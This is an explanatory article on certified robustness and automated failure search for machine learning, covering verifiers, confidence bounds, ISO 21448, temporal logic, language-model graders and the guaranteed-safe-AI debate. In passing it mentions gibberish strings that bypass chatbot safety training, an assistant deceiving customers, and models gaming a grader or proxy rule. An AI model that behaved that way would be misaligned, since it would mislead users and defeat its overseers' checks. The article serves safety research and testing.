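# Certified robustness and automated search for unanticipated failures in machine learning

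## What a certificate claims and what a search reports

Certified robustness and automated failure search are two ways to check how a machine learning system will behave on untested inputs. Certifying a model means proving that it behaves as specified on every input in a set that engineers define in advance. In automated failure search, a program looks for inputs or situations in which the model fails, including ones that no engineer had listed. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because certified accuracy and scores under attack are both reported as percentages and described as "robust".

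Much of the work on certification and automated search began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Average accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal these failures. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier labels it a race car with the same confidence. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a sound clip that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting", and strings of gibberish that bypass a chatbot's safety training.

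### Specifications, verifiers and failure tests

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. To a programmer, as Kohli and colleagues point out, a bug is any behaviour that departs from it. A specification might hold a controller to a speed limit, or require a model's predictions to obey the laws of physics. Research on certificates has mostly worked with a plainer one, local robustness. A classifier F, which assigns a class F(x) to each input x, is locally robust at x with radius ε if

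for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that the claim covers, here every x′ within distance ε of x. The subscript p specifies the norm, or how distance is measured, and three values are common. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the change, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single coordinate. A radius is uninterpretable without its norm, because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting each number by 2/255, the 0.0078 of the sloth picture, produces a change of size 0.0078 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 0.43 in ℓ2 and about 24 in ℓ1.

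The formula requires only that the class stay the same, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label is locally robust everywhere. The usual score, certified accuracy, therefore counts a test input only if the model classifies it correctly and a verifier has proved it stable.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. Complete verification of deep networks is NP-complete, and Mangal and colleagues report that existing complete methods have difficulty with networks of modern size. Many verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete, and sometimes stop without a result. Stopping without a result is not evidence that an adversarial example exists, because the property may hold and the verifier's bound may be too loose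 to prove it.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides certified defences into deterministic and probabilistic ones. Probabilistic guarantees rely on extensive sampling and have a small chance of being wrong. Public leaderboards usually require at least 99.9% confidence from probabilistic methods, which allows an error probability of up to 0.1%.

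A search needs a failure test and a way to generate inputs. The failure test is the rule, program, model or person that determines whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. This test is trivial for local robustness, where a program can compare two class labels, but it can be the hardest part of a search for chatbot failures. Engineers call a search "falsification" when it looks for a violation of a given specification.

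### A lower bound and an upper bound

A certificate makes the universal claim that no input in a given set fails, while a search can establish only the existential claim that some input fails, by finding one. A single counterexample refutes the universal claim, but a search that finds none does not prove it. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that an engineer whose tests find n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, whereas security requires some assurance that at most n do. They quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

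The asymmetry is useful in practice because it lets two measurements bound a model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change in the perturbation set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a sound verifier never certifies an input that isn't robust, though an incomplete one may fail to certify some that are. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, is an upper bound because an untried attack might cause more errors.

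Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. An attack breaks 20 of those, leaving 70, and a verifier proves 55 of the 70 stable. The model's true robust accuracy on these pictures is then between 55% and 70%, with 15 pictures neither broken nor proved stable. A stronger attack might break 5 of the 15 and a tighter verifier might prove another 6 stable, which would narrow the interval to between 61% and 65% without any change in the model.

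Both kinds of improvement take computing time. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes this trade-off for attacks, where stronger attacks lower the reported accuracy and so tighten the upper bound. For verifiers, Maleki and Adibi give an example in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) with a single network that reads handwritten digits. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs, a slower one 22%, and the two in sequence 36%, while the upper bound was 48%. An assessor who saw only the 14% would have thought the network far more fragile than one who saw the 36%. The terminology can also mislead, because Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", the name Mangal and colleagues give to the share that survives attack.

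The gap between the bounds can be narrow or nearly as wide as possible. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They trained one on adversarial examples alone and the other to learn from the first, with an objective that also rewarded provable stability. AutoAttack, in the table, is a standard set of attacks.

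| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| With a term for certification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The certifiable network's true robust accuracy is known to within 3.3 percentage points, while the other network's could be anywhere from about 0 to 72.41%. The network without a certificate is more accurate on ordinary pictures by more than nine points. It may well be more robust too, but nobody can prove that, so a buyer has to decide how much a proof is worth.

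The two bounds enclose the same quantity only if both measurements use the same network, test inputs, denominator and perturbation set. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares empirical robustness with certified accuracy and finds the empirical figure higher in every row, by up to 30 points. But the empirical figure is a share of the correctly classified inputs, while the certified figure is a share of all inputs. In the example of the 100 pictures, dividing by only the correctly classified ones would turn 70% into 78%. The paper also measures the attack's budget in the ℓ∞ norm and the certificate's radius in ℓ2, so it offers the comparison only as a consistency check. When the measurements do match, the comparison also tests the software, because one of the two programs must have a bug if an attack breaks an input that a deterministic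 verifier has certified.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

A failure can surprise engineers in several ways, and certificates and searches help with some more than others. The mildest surprise is a new input that triggers a failure already defined. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average, but a directed search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. Nobody had known that these mazes would cause this familiar failure. Both methods work best on this kind of surprise. A certificate rules out such inputs throughout the set it covers, and a search can find them quickly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, 2019) reports that search found catastrophic failures in humanoid control and simulated driving in minutes to hours, while standard evaluation took days.

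Some failures come from a kind of input change that engineers did not anticipate. Suppose that they have certified a face recogniser against small shifts in every pixel, and an attacker wears specially patterned eyeglasses, a physical attack that researchers have demonstrated. The eyeglasses change a few pixels by a large amount, so the picture lies outside the perturbation set and the certificate, though still true, does not apply to it. A search can find this failure only if its generator can produce such pictures. Engineers can enlarge the perturbation set to include the eyeglasses once they know about them, but this does not protect against changes they have yet to anticipate.

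Goodfellow and Papernot give two reasons why this gap is hard to close. First, nobody can list all the natural inputs around which a classifier should be stable. Second, researchers use small norm balls as a convenient stand-in for the region in which the class should stay constant, but the true region is presumably larger, less regular and harder to specify.

The worst case is a new kind of bad behaviour. For example, a team might test a customer-service chatbot for insults when it also discloses other customers' addresses. A proof about insults would not cover the disclosures. A search may generate a transcript that contains an address and record it as a pass, because the failure test checks only for insults. With a broader failure test, such as a person reading the transcripts without a checklist, a search has some chance of catching behaviour that no one had defined, whereas a certificate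 covers only what is in its specification.

How far a search gets depends on how it judges failure, and even a perfect judge does not guarantee a usable test. Shah (2019), in the research digest *Alignment Newsletter #43*, discusses a proposal by the AI alignment theorist Paul Christiano. It assumes an oracle that labels any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computing power and unlimited access to the oracle, one could search all possible environments, train the agent to avoid each catastrophe found, and repeat until none remained. But if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce the catastrophic outcome whatever the agent does, so no agent can pass. A usable test must therefore either take the agent's actions into account or restrict the environments.

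### Christiano's argument about the worst case

In 2018 Christiano explained why the search and proof methods of the time were both inadequate for powerful systems. He was concerned with failures that do irreversible damage, so good average performance was not enough. He cared most about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to pursue the wrong goal, and less about benign ones, in which a novel situation makes it behave oddly.

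Christiano argued against search with a hypothetical calculation in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year has about 31.5 million seconds and 2^25 is about 33.6 million, so a year of search finds about 25 failures. Doubling the effort adds one. Systems run for far longer in deployment than in testing. If a million copies of the system ran for a year and encountered failures at the same rate per second, they would encounter about 20 failures that the testers had not, since a million is roughly 2^20. Christiano assumed the doubling for illustration and did not measure it on any system. The argument requires only a long series of increasingly rare failures. It is weaker if failures share a few causes, so that fixing one removes many others.

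This arithmetic doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof covers every input in the set at once. Christiano still had two objections. Proving anything about a large model is hard, and for the failures that matter most, nobody can write down what to prove. He thought the first problem, complexity, was manageable if engineers can train the model to be easy to verify and need only an undemanding property that it satisfies with room to spare. The two CIFAR-10 networks support this on a small scale, since training for certification raised the provable share from about zero to 65%. The second problem, specification, at first seemed to him fatal to the approach. As a partial remedy, he suggested using a trustworthy model of a human overseer as the specification. This model could be slow because it would not have to run in deployment.

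He also recast verification as a kind of search. An ordinary adversary looks for one bad input. Proving that none exists by showing that each input is harmless would take an exponentially long list. A stronger adversary could also choose things that no real input could produce. If even this adversary fails, no real attack exists, and the proof of its failure can be short.

For example, suppose a network computes a safety margin m = 3 + a − b, where the internal values a and b both equal an input x between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 3. An adversary that may set a and b separately within that range can lower m to 1 by choosing a = −1 and b = 1. The margin is still positive, so the proof succeeds. With 1 in place of 3, the true margin is always 1, but the same adversary can lower m to −1, so the proof fails even though the property holds. The method is sound but incomplete, and how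 often it fails on true properties depends on which extra powers the adversary has.

Christiano hoped that such an adversary could work against a catastrophe-checker instead of a formal specification. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later essay, adopts his notion of acceptable behaviour for this purpose. The standard for acceptable behaviour is set so that a model is good enough if it always meets the standard and earns a high average reward.

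Shah was not persuaded, because although an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, he saw no way to know that it had. He thought verification against a slow overseer was possible in theory but would take a great deal of resources in practice, because most verification techniques assume fast and unlimited access to the specification. Someone would also have to extend the overseer's judgements to all possible inputs. A fair reply to the objection about resources is that verification may add little to what training already requires if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the model's capacity. The objection about knowing is harder to answer, because an outside observer can't distinguish a search that has found every failure from one that has missed some.

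*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores how to estimate the probability of a rare failure without finding an input that causes it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated risk of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small, if the necessary estimators can be built.

### A confidence bound from random trials

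There is an older and humbler way to estimate a failure rate, which is to draw inputs at random and count. Suppose that each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Choose a small error probability α, and find the p at which a clean run of n trials would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n).

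After n independent trials with no failures, the one-sided upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − α^(1/n). If the true rate were higher than this, the probability of seeing no failures would have been less than α. With α = 0.05, a hundred clean trials give a limit of 2.95% and a thousand give 0.30%. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The 95% confidence describes the procedure, meaning that over many such rounds of testing, the limit falls below the true rate at most one time in twenty. It is not a 95% probability that this particular system fails less often than the limit.

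If some trials fail, the same reasoning applies to the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer, and the result is called a Clopper–Pearson bound. Certificates based on many noisy copies of an input use the corresponding lower bound on the probability of a class. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 200 samples and attributes much of the gap between its certified and empirical figures to that small number. Even if all 200 copies agree, the bound at α = 0.05 can only show that the class has a probability of at least 98.5%.

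The formula also gives a loose bound when only a few cases are tested. The "about 0%" for the uncertified CIFAR-10 network is based on the first ten test pictures, none of which the verifier proved robust within 1,000 seconds. If those ten are treated as a random sample, the upper limit on the provable share is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

Any such number is valid only if the trials are independent, the inputs come from the distribution that the claim concerns, and the failure test catches every failure. A directed search picks its next input based on how promising earlier ones looked, which breaks the first two conditions, so the number of inputs it has tried cannot be used as n.

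## Deciding which failures can be written down in advance

Before computing a certificate or starting a search, engineers have to list what could go wrong and decide how much of it they can state precisely. The methods they can use for each hazard depend on whether a rule can detect the bad outcome and whether anyone can describe the relevant inputs as a set. The table gives an example of each combination for three systems: a classifier that reads road signs, a flight controller that keeps aircraft apart, and a language-model assistant that answers customers and can make payments.

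| Rule for the outcome? | Set of inputs? | Methods available | Road-sign classifier | Flight controller | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Proof, directed search, random trials | A stop sign gets another label although no pixel has changed by more than 2/255 | Two aircraft come too close, from any starting positions and speeds within stated ranges | The payment software sends money without an approval on record, whatever text the model produces |
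| Yes | No | Search with the rule as failure test; the same rule as an alarm in operation | A stop sign under snow or graffiti gets another label | Two aircraft come too close after a manoeuvre that nobody modelled | The assistant discloses another customer's address in an ordinary conversation |
| No | Yes | People or a model grade the output for every listed input, or for a random sample | Two signs from the national catalogue appear together, and it takes judgement to say which one applies | Within the stated ranges, alerts are so abrupt that pilots stop trusting them | The assistant gives harmful advice in reply to one of 500 listed medical questions |
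| No | No | Open-ended exploration, incident reports, monitoring | A sign appears that nobody included in the specification | Crew and controller work against each other in an unusual emergency | The assistant deceives a customer over weeks of conversation |

Each of the three systems has hazards in all four rows, so engineers have to sort the hazards one by one and cannot call a whole system verifiable or unverifiable.

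A set of inputs is useful only if failures inside it matter. The set of all messages of up to 1,000 characters is easy to describe, but most of those messages are gibberish that no customer would send. If an assistant misbehaved on some of the gibberish, the proof would fail without showing whether the assistant is safe with customers. The messages customers might really send have no such simple description.

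The answer to both questions is yes for the payment hazard because the proof concerns the ordinary software around the model. That software refuses any payment without an approval, so the proof holds whatever text the model produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars. Engineers can write down what it means for the whole car to drive safely even when they cannot define correct output for the component that detects objects. The proof covers less than it may seem to, because an assistant that talks a customer into approving a bad payment still satisfies the requirement. That hazard belongs in the bottom row.

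### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Car makers sort driving scenarios by whether each one is known and whether it is hazardous. This division comes from the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with vehicles that cause danger although nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and slows the vehicle on a highway. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and software.

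A limit on performance or a gap in the specification may cause such behaviour. ISO's example of a gap is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification does not include it. ISO adds that a gap may be known or unknown at any point in the system's life.

Scenarios therefore fall into four areas: known and safe, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and safe. ISO's 2021 draft calls the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. Manufacturers can reduce Area 2 by changing the system or restricting where it operates. They can't list the scenarios in Area 3, so ISO asks them to evaluate the residual risk it poses. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the aim as a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering further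 unsafe scenarios.

A manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, for example one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. It then chooses a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion. The zero-failure formula gives the number of hours needed. If the criterion were one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours without one for 95% confidence, and those hours would have to resemble the driving that customers will do. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also has a clause on monitoring for incidents in the field after release. Attacks on a vehicle's security come under a separate standard, so ISO 21448 covers a stop sign under snow but may not cover one that an attacker has altered.

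Knowing about a scenario is different from being able to describe it formally. The set of small pixel changes to a stop sign is easy to define, although nobody has looked at every pattern in it. Conversely, a company may know that its assistant sometimes gives harmful advice and still have no rule that detects such advice.

### Turning a requirement into a number

For a hazard with both a rule and a set, engineers can write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One version, signal temporal logic, is in wide use for cars, aircraft and other machines under software control, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities. "Separation always exceeds 500 feet" becomes

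always (d(t) > 500),

where d(t) is the distance in feet between two aircraft at time t. A simulated flight either satisfies this formula or violates it, but the formula also yields a number, called the temporal-logic robustness of the flight:

ρ = the minimum over t of (d(t) − 500).

If the separation at four successive moments is 900, 640, 520 and 700 feet, then ρ = 20, and the aircraft met the requirement with 20 feet to spare. If the third value were 470, ρ would be −30. A negative score means a violation and gives its size.

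Longer formulas follow the same pattern. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A moment is safe if either distance is large enough, so

ρ = the minimum over t of max(dₕ(t) − 500, dᵥ(t) − 100),

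where dₕ is the horizontal and dᵥ the vertical distance. Aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically score max(−50, 60) = 60 at that moment.

A verifier and a search can now use the same statement. The verifier tries to prove that ρ stays above zero for every disturbance in a given set, such as gusts of wind or turns by the other pilot. The search looks for the disturbance in that set with the lowest ρ, and it has found a failure as soon as ρ is negative. A flight with a ρ of 20 is a better place to continue the search than one with a ρ of 400, although both satisfy the requirement. If the verifier proves that ρ never falls below 5 and the lowest ρ the search finds is 12, the worst case lies between 5 and 12 feet, provided that both programs use the same model of the aircraft.

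The score has weaknesses as a guide. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values dominate it. Suppose one pair of aircraft passes at the same height, 540 feet apart, and another pair passes with one aircraft 120 feet directly above the other. The raw scores are 40 and 20, so the second pair looks closer to a violation. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.08 and 0.20, which reverses the order. The minimum also depends on a single moment, so changing any other part of the flight may not affect the score, which gives the search no direction. Researchers have proposed smooth approximations for this reason. Finally, ρ measures how close the aircraft come to breaking the written rule, which may not match how much danger they are in. Aircraft 470 feet apart get the same score whether they are converging or flying apart.

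How engineers phrase a requirement also determines whether a search can refute it. No finite run can violate "the car eventually reaches its goal", because the car might still arrive later. If the requirement is instead that the car come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds, a 100-second run shows whether the car met it.

### Failures that no rule captures

Temporal logic works because distance and time are already numbers, but much of what people want from a language-model assistant is not numerical. For example, an assistant might be required to give the same answer to any two questions with the same meaning. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two letters but reverses a question, while a complete rewording may preserve its meaning, so simply counting changed characters or words does not measure how far apart two questions are in meaning. A list of approved synonyms does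 define a set of allowed rewordings, but a certificate for that set covers only word swaps. Outputs are also hard to check. As Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, one prompt can have many valid answers and many invalid ones that look just as plausible, so a program cannot compare the reply with a single correct text.

Harmful advice is even harder to define, because the harm happens outside the conversation. Whether a reply hurts someone depends on that person's circumstances and on what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust definition would need a very detailed model of the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the assistant believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

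Deception raises the same problem about beliefs and adds one about intent. Checking whether a statement is false isn't enough to detect deception, because a false statement may be an honest mistake and a true one can mislead. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context, which would pass a test for false content. Difficulties like this at first led Christiano to think the specification problem was fatal to verification.

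Engineers often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the harm. For example, they might forbid any reply that states a drug dose in milligrams. A model trained to satisfy that rule might learn to write "half the packet" instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system is good at optimising. A deliberately strict rule is more robust. If an assistant may only quote passages from an approved leaflet, it can't invent a dose, and a program can check the quotation. However, the assistant also loses most of its usefulness.

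Another option is to learn the specification from examples of what people prefer. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences equally well. The learned specification is also itself a network that people can't easily read.

### A language model as the failure test

A language model can apply a standard that nobody has formalised. Engineers describe the unwanted behaviour in ordinary words, and the model reads each transcript and returns a verdict or a score. It accepts different wordings of a correct answer, and its score can guide a search as ρ guides a search for near-collisions.

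Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure, and that the grading model catches 8 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. Reviewers then read about 108 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 8 of the 10 failures. They could find the other two only if they also checked a sample of the transcripts that passed.

These misses weaken statistical claims too. Let s be the share of real failures that the grading model catches. If it flags nothing in n independent trials, the upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is

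(1 − α^(1/n)) / s,

which for a thousand trials, α = 0.05 and s = 0.8 is 0.37% instead of 0.30%. The correction is small when s is large and well measured. People can estimate s for insults or bad medical advice by grading a sample themselves, but nobody can estimate it for a kind of failure that has never occurred to anyone.

The grading model's mistakes are more common among the results of a directed search, because the search keeps the transcripts that score worst, and a harmless transcript that the grading model scores wrongly can rank alongside a real failure. If engineers then train the assistant until the grading model no longer flags its replies, they may get replies that the grading model rates as acceptable but that aren't, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

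The grading model is a mathematical function like any other network, so one can state formally that its score stays below a threshold for every input in a set. But a proof of that statement would establish only that the grading model never flags a failure. Using a grading model also makes results harder to repeat. Badagi and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn that an evaluation can return different scores on different days and that a provider may update a model without notice. Both problems apply to a grading model that runs on a provider's servers, so an assessor should record its version and instructions along with the results. Badagi and colleagues recommend deterministic checks first, with grading by meaning only where it is necessary. For the address hazard in the table, a program would compare each reply with the stored addresses before any model grades it.

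### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach meant to keep mathematical guarantees even for systems that act in open-ended surroundings. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model lets engineers verify statements about consequences, such as whether a vehicle hits anyone, rather than only how outputs relate to inputs.

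For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked list of traffic and safety rules, and the world model would cover the car's parts, other road users, road layouts and weather. While the car drives, monitors check that the world model's assumptions still hold. If any fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

The proposal ranks the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For specifications, level 2 of 7 is a natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets, level 3 is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, and level 7 would be a complete encoding of everything people might want. For verifiers, automated red-teaming is at level 4 of 10, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the input space it has not yet covered.

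Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may be wrong and show how to account for this in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so a guarantee over many steps requires an extremely reliable model.

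### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only bugs in the program, not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

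Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would be another obstacle. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers the necessary biology far beyond the state of the art. Dickson adds that a customer cannot confirm that a proof describes the chatbot at the other end of an internet connection.

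One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had made a narrower proposal, for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of pathogens but no simulated bodies. It replaces "harmful DNA", which has no rule, with a rule that a machine can apply, though a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list gets through. In another reply, Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. A specification can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be that harm stays below a stated rate.

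Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without the exact temperature or complete starting data. Guarantees can also cover short periods, with a new check before each extension. In one design, the verifier confirms only that a capable controller keeps the system in states from which a simpler backup can recover, so the verifier needs to look just a few steps ahead.

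These replies work well for temperatures and distances but are less convincing for people, because a sound model of a person has to allow everything the person might do. If a pedestrian may run in any direction at any moment, a car can be provably safe only by driving very slowly nearby. Similarly, almost no advice is provably harmless if a customer may react to it in any way. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, and the general answer about soundness does not settle that. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate. Monitors in operation can detect some of the cases in which it isn't, so they are useful even with a guarantee, contrary to what another reader thought.

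### What the programmes had delivered by 2026

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) said in a November 2025 interview that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand. That strand never began, and ARIA now lists it as cancelled. The tool-building strand, which had concentrated on control systems for physical machines, now covers mathematical assurance more generally, including the verification of software and hardware.

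In May 2026, ARIA announced a revised thesis on its *Safeguarded AI* page, with a focus on tools and cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. The plan does not include a world model and specification for a general-purpose assistant. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, and the thesis cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

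That experiment is evidence that AI can speed up the writing of software, but not that it can supply accurate models of bodies or societies. Dickson had predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving theorems than with modelling and specification. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

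## Computing a certificate by bounding a network's outputs

When engineers have both a rule for the outcome and a set of inputs, they can try to prove that the rule holds on the whole set. Testing the inputs one at a time would never finish, because even a short interval contains infinitely many numbers. A verifier instead computes limits that the output cannot cross anywhere in the set, and if those limits satisfy the rule, every input does. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

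y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks. It turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. Suppose x can be any number from −0.5 to 1 and the specification is y > 0.

### One small network, bounded three ways

Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Here x + 1 lies between 0.5 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that y > 0. The lower bound pairs the smallest ReLU(x + 1), at x = −0.5, with the largest ReLU(x), at x = 1, just as Christiano's adversary could set two linked values separately.

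Linear relaxation avoids this by keeping x in the calculation. Since x + 1 is positive throughout, ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. The graph of ReLU(x) bends at 0, but on this interval it lies between two straight lines:

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 0.5).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Subtracting it from x + 1 gives

y ≥ (x + 1) − (2/3)(x + 0.5) = x/3 + 2/3,

which is smallest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. Subtracting the lower line gives y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. So y lies between 0.5 and 1, and the property holds.

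Another option is to split the interval at the bend. From −0.5 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y = x + 1, which runs from 0.5 to 1. From 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x and y is always 1. The network is linear on each part, so these bounds are exact, and their combined range is again 0.5 to 1. The linear relaxation happened to be exact too, which is unusual in larger networks. Splitting also helps interval arithmetic, which by itself gives a lower bound of 0.5 on each of the three pieces from −0.5 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.

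If the specification had been y > 0.6, none of these bounds could have proved it. The relaxation's worst case would have been x = −0.5, and running the network there gives y = 0.5, which is a counterexample.

### The same methods on a full-size classifier

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Certification methods bound the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for every rival, the classifier is correct on the whole perturbation set.

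Interval bound propagation applies interval arithmetic to one layer after another. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative weights set to 0, and W⁻ the same with its positive weights set to 0. The outputs then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The verifier applies ReLU to both limits and passes them to the next layer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes this as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. But as in the toy example, every layer combines values that cannot occur together, so the ranges can become very wide in a deep network.

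The CROWN family of verifiers generalises the two lines. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. The verifier works back from the margin to the input, replacing each ReLU with its upper line where the ReLU lowers the margin and its lower line where it raises it. The result is one linear function of the input, which is easy to minimise over a box to get a lower bound on the margin. One version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise this bound.

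If the bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, branch and bound splits the problem into cases. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats each sign as a separate case. It drops each case whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. This method is complete for ReLU networks. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor and uses the signs assumed in each case to tighten that case's bounds.

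### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set, as x + 1 does in the toy network, and unstable if the sign can change. Only unstable ReLUs need lines or splits. Splitting k unstable ReLUs gives up to 2^k cases, about a million for k = 20 and 10^90 for k = 300. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method does so for every network.

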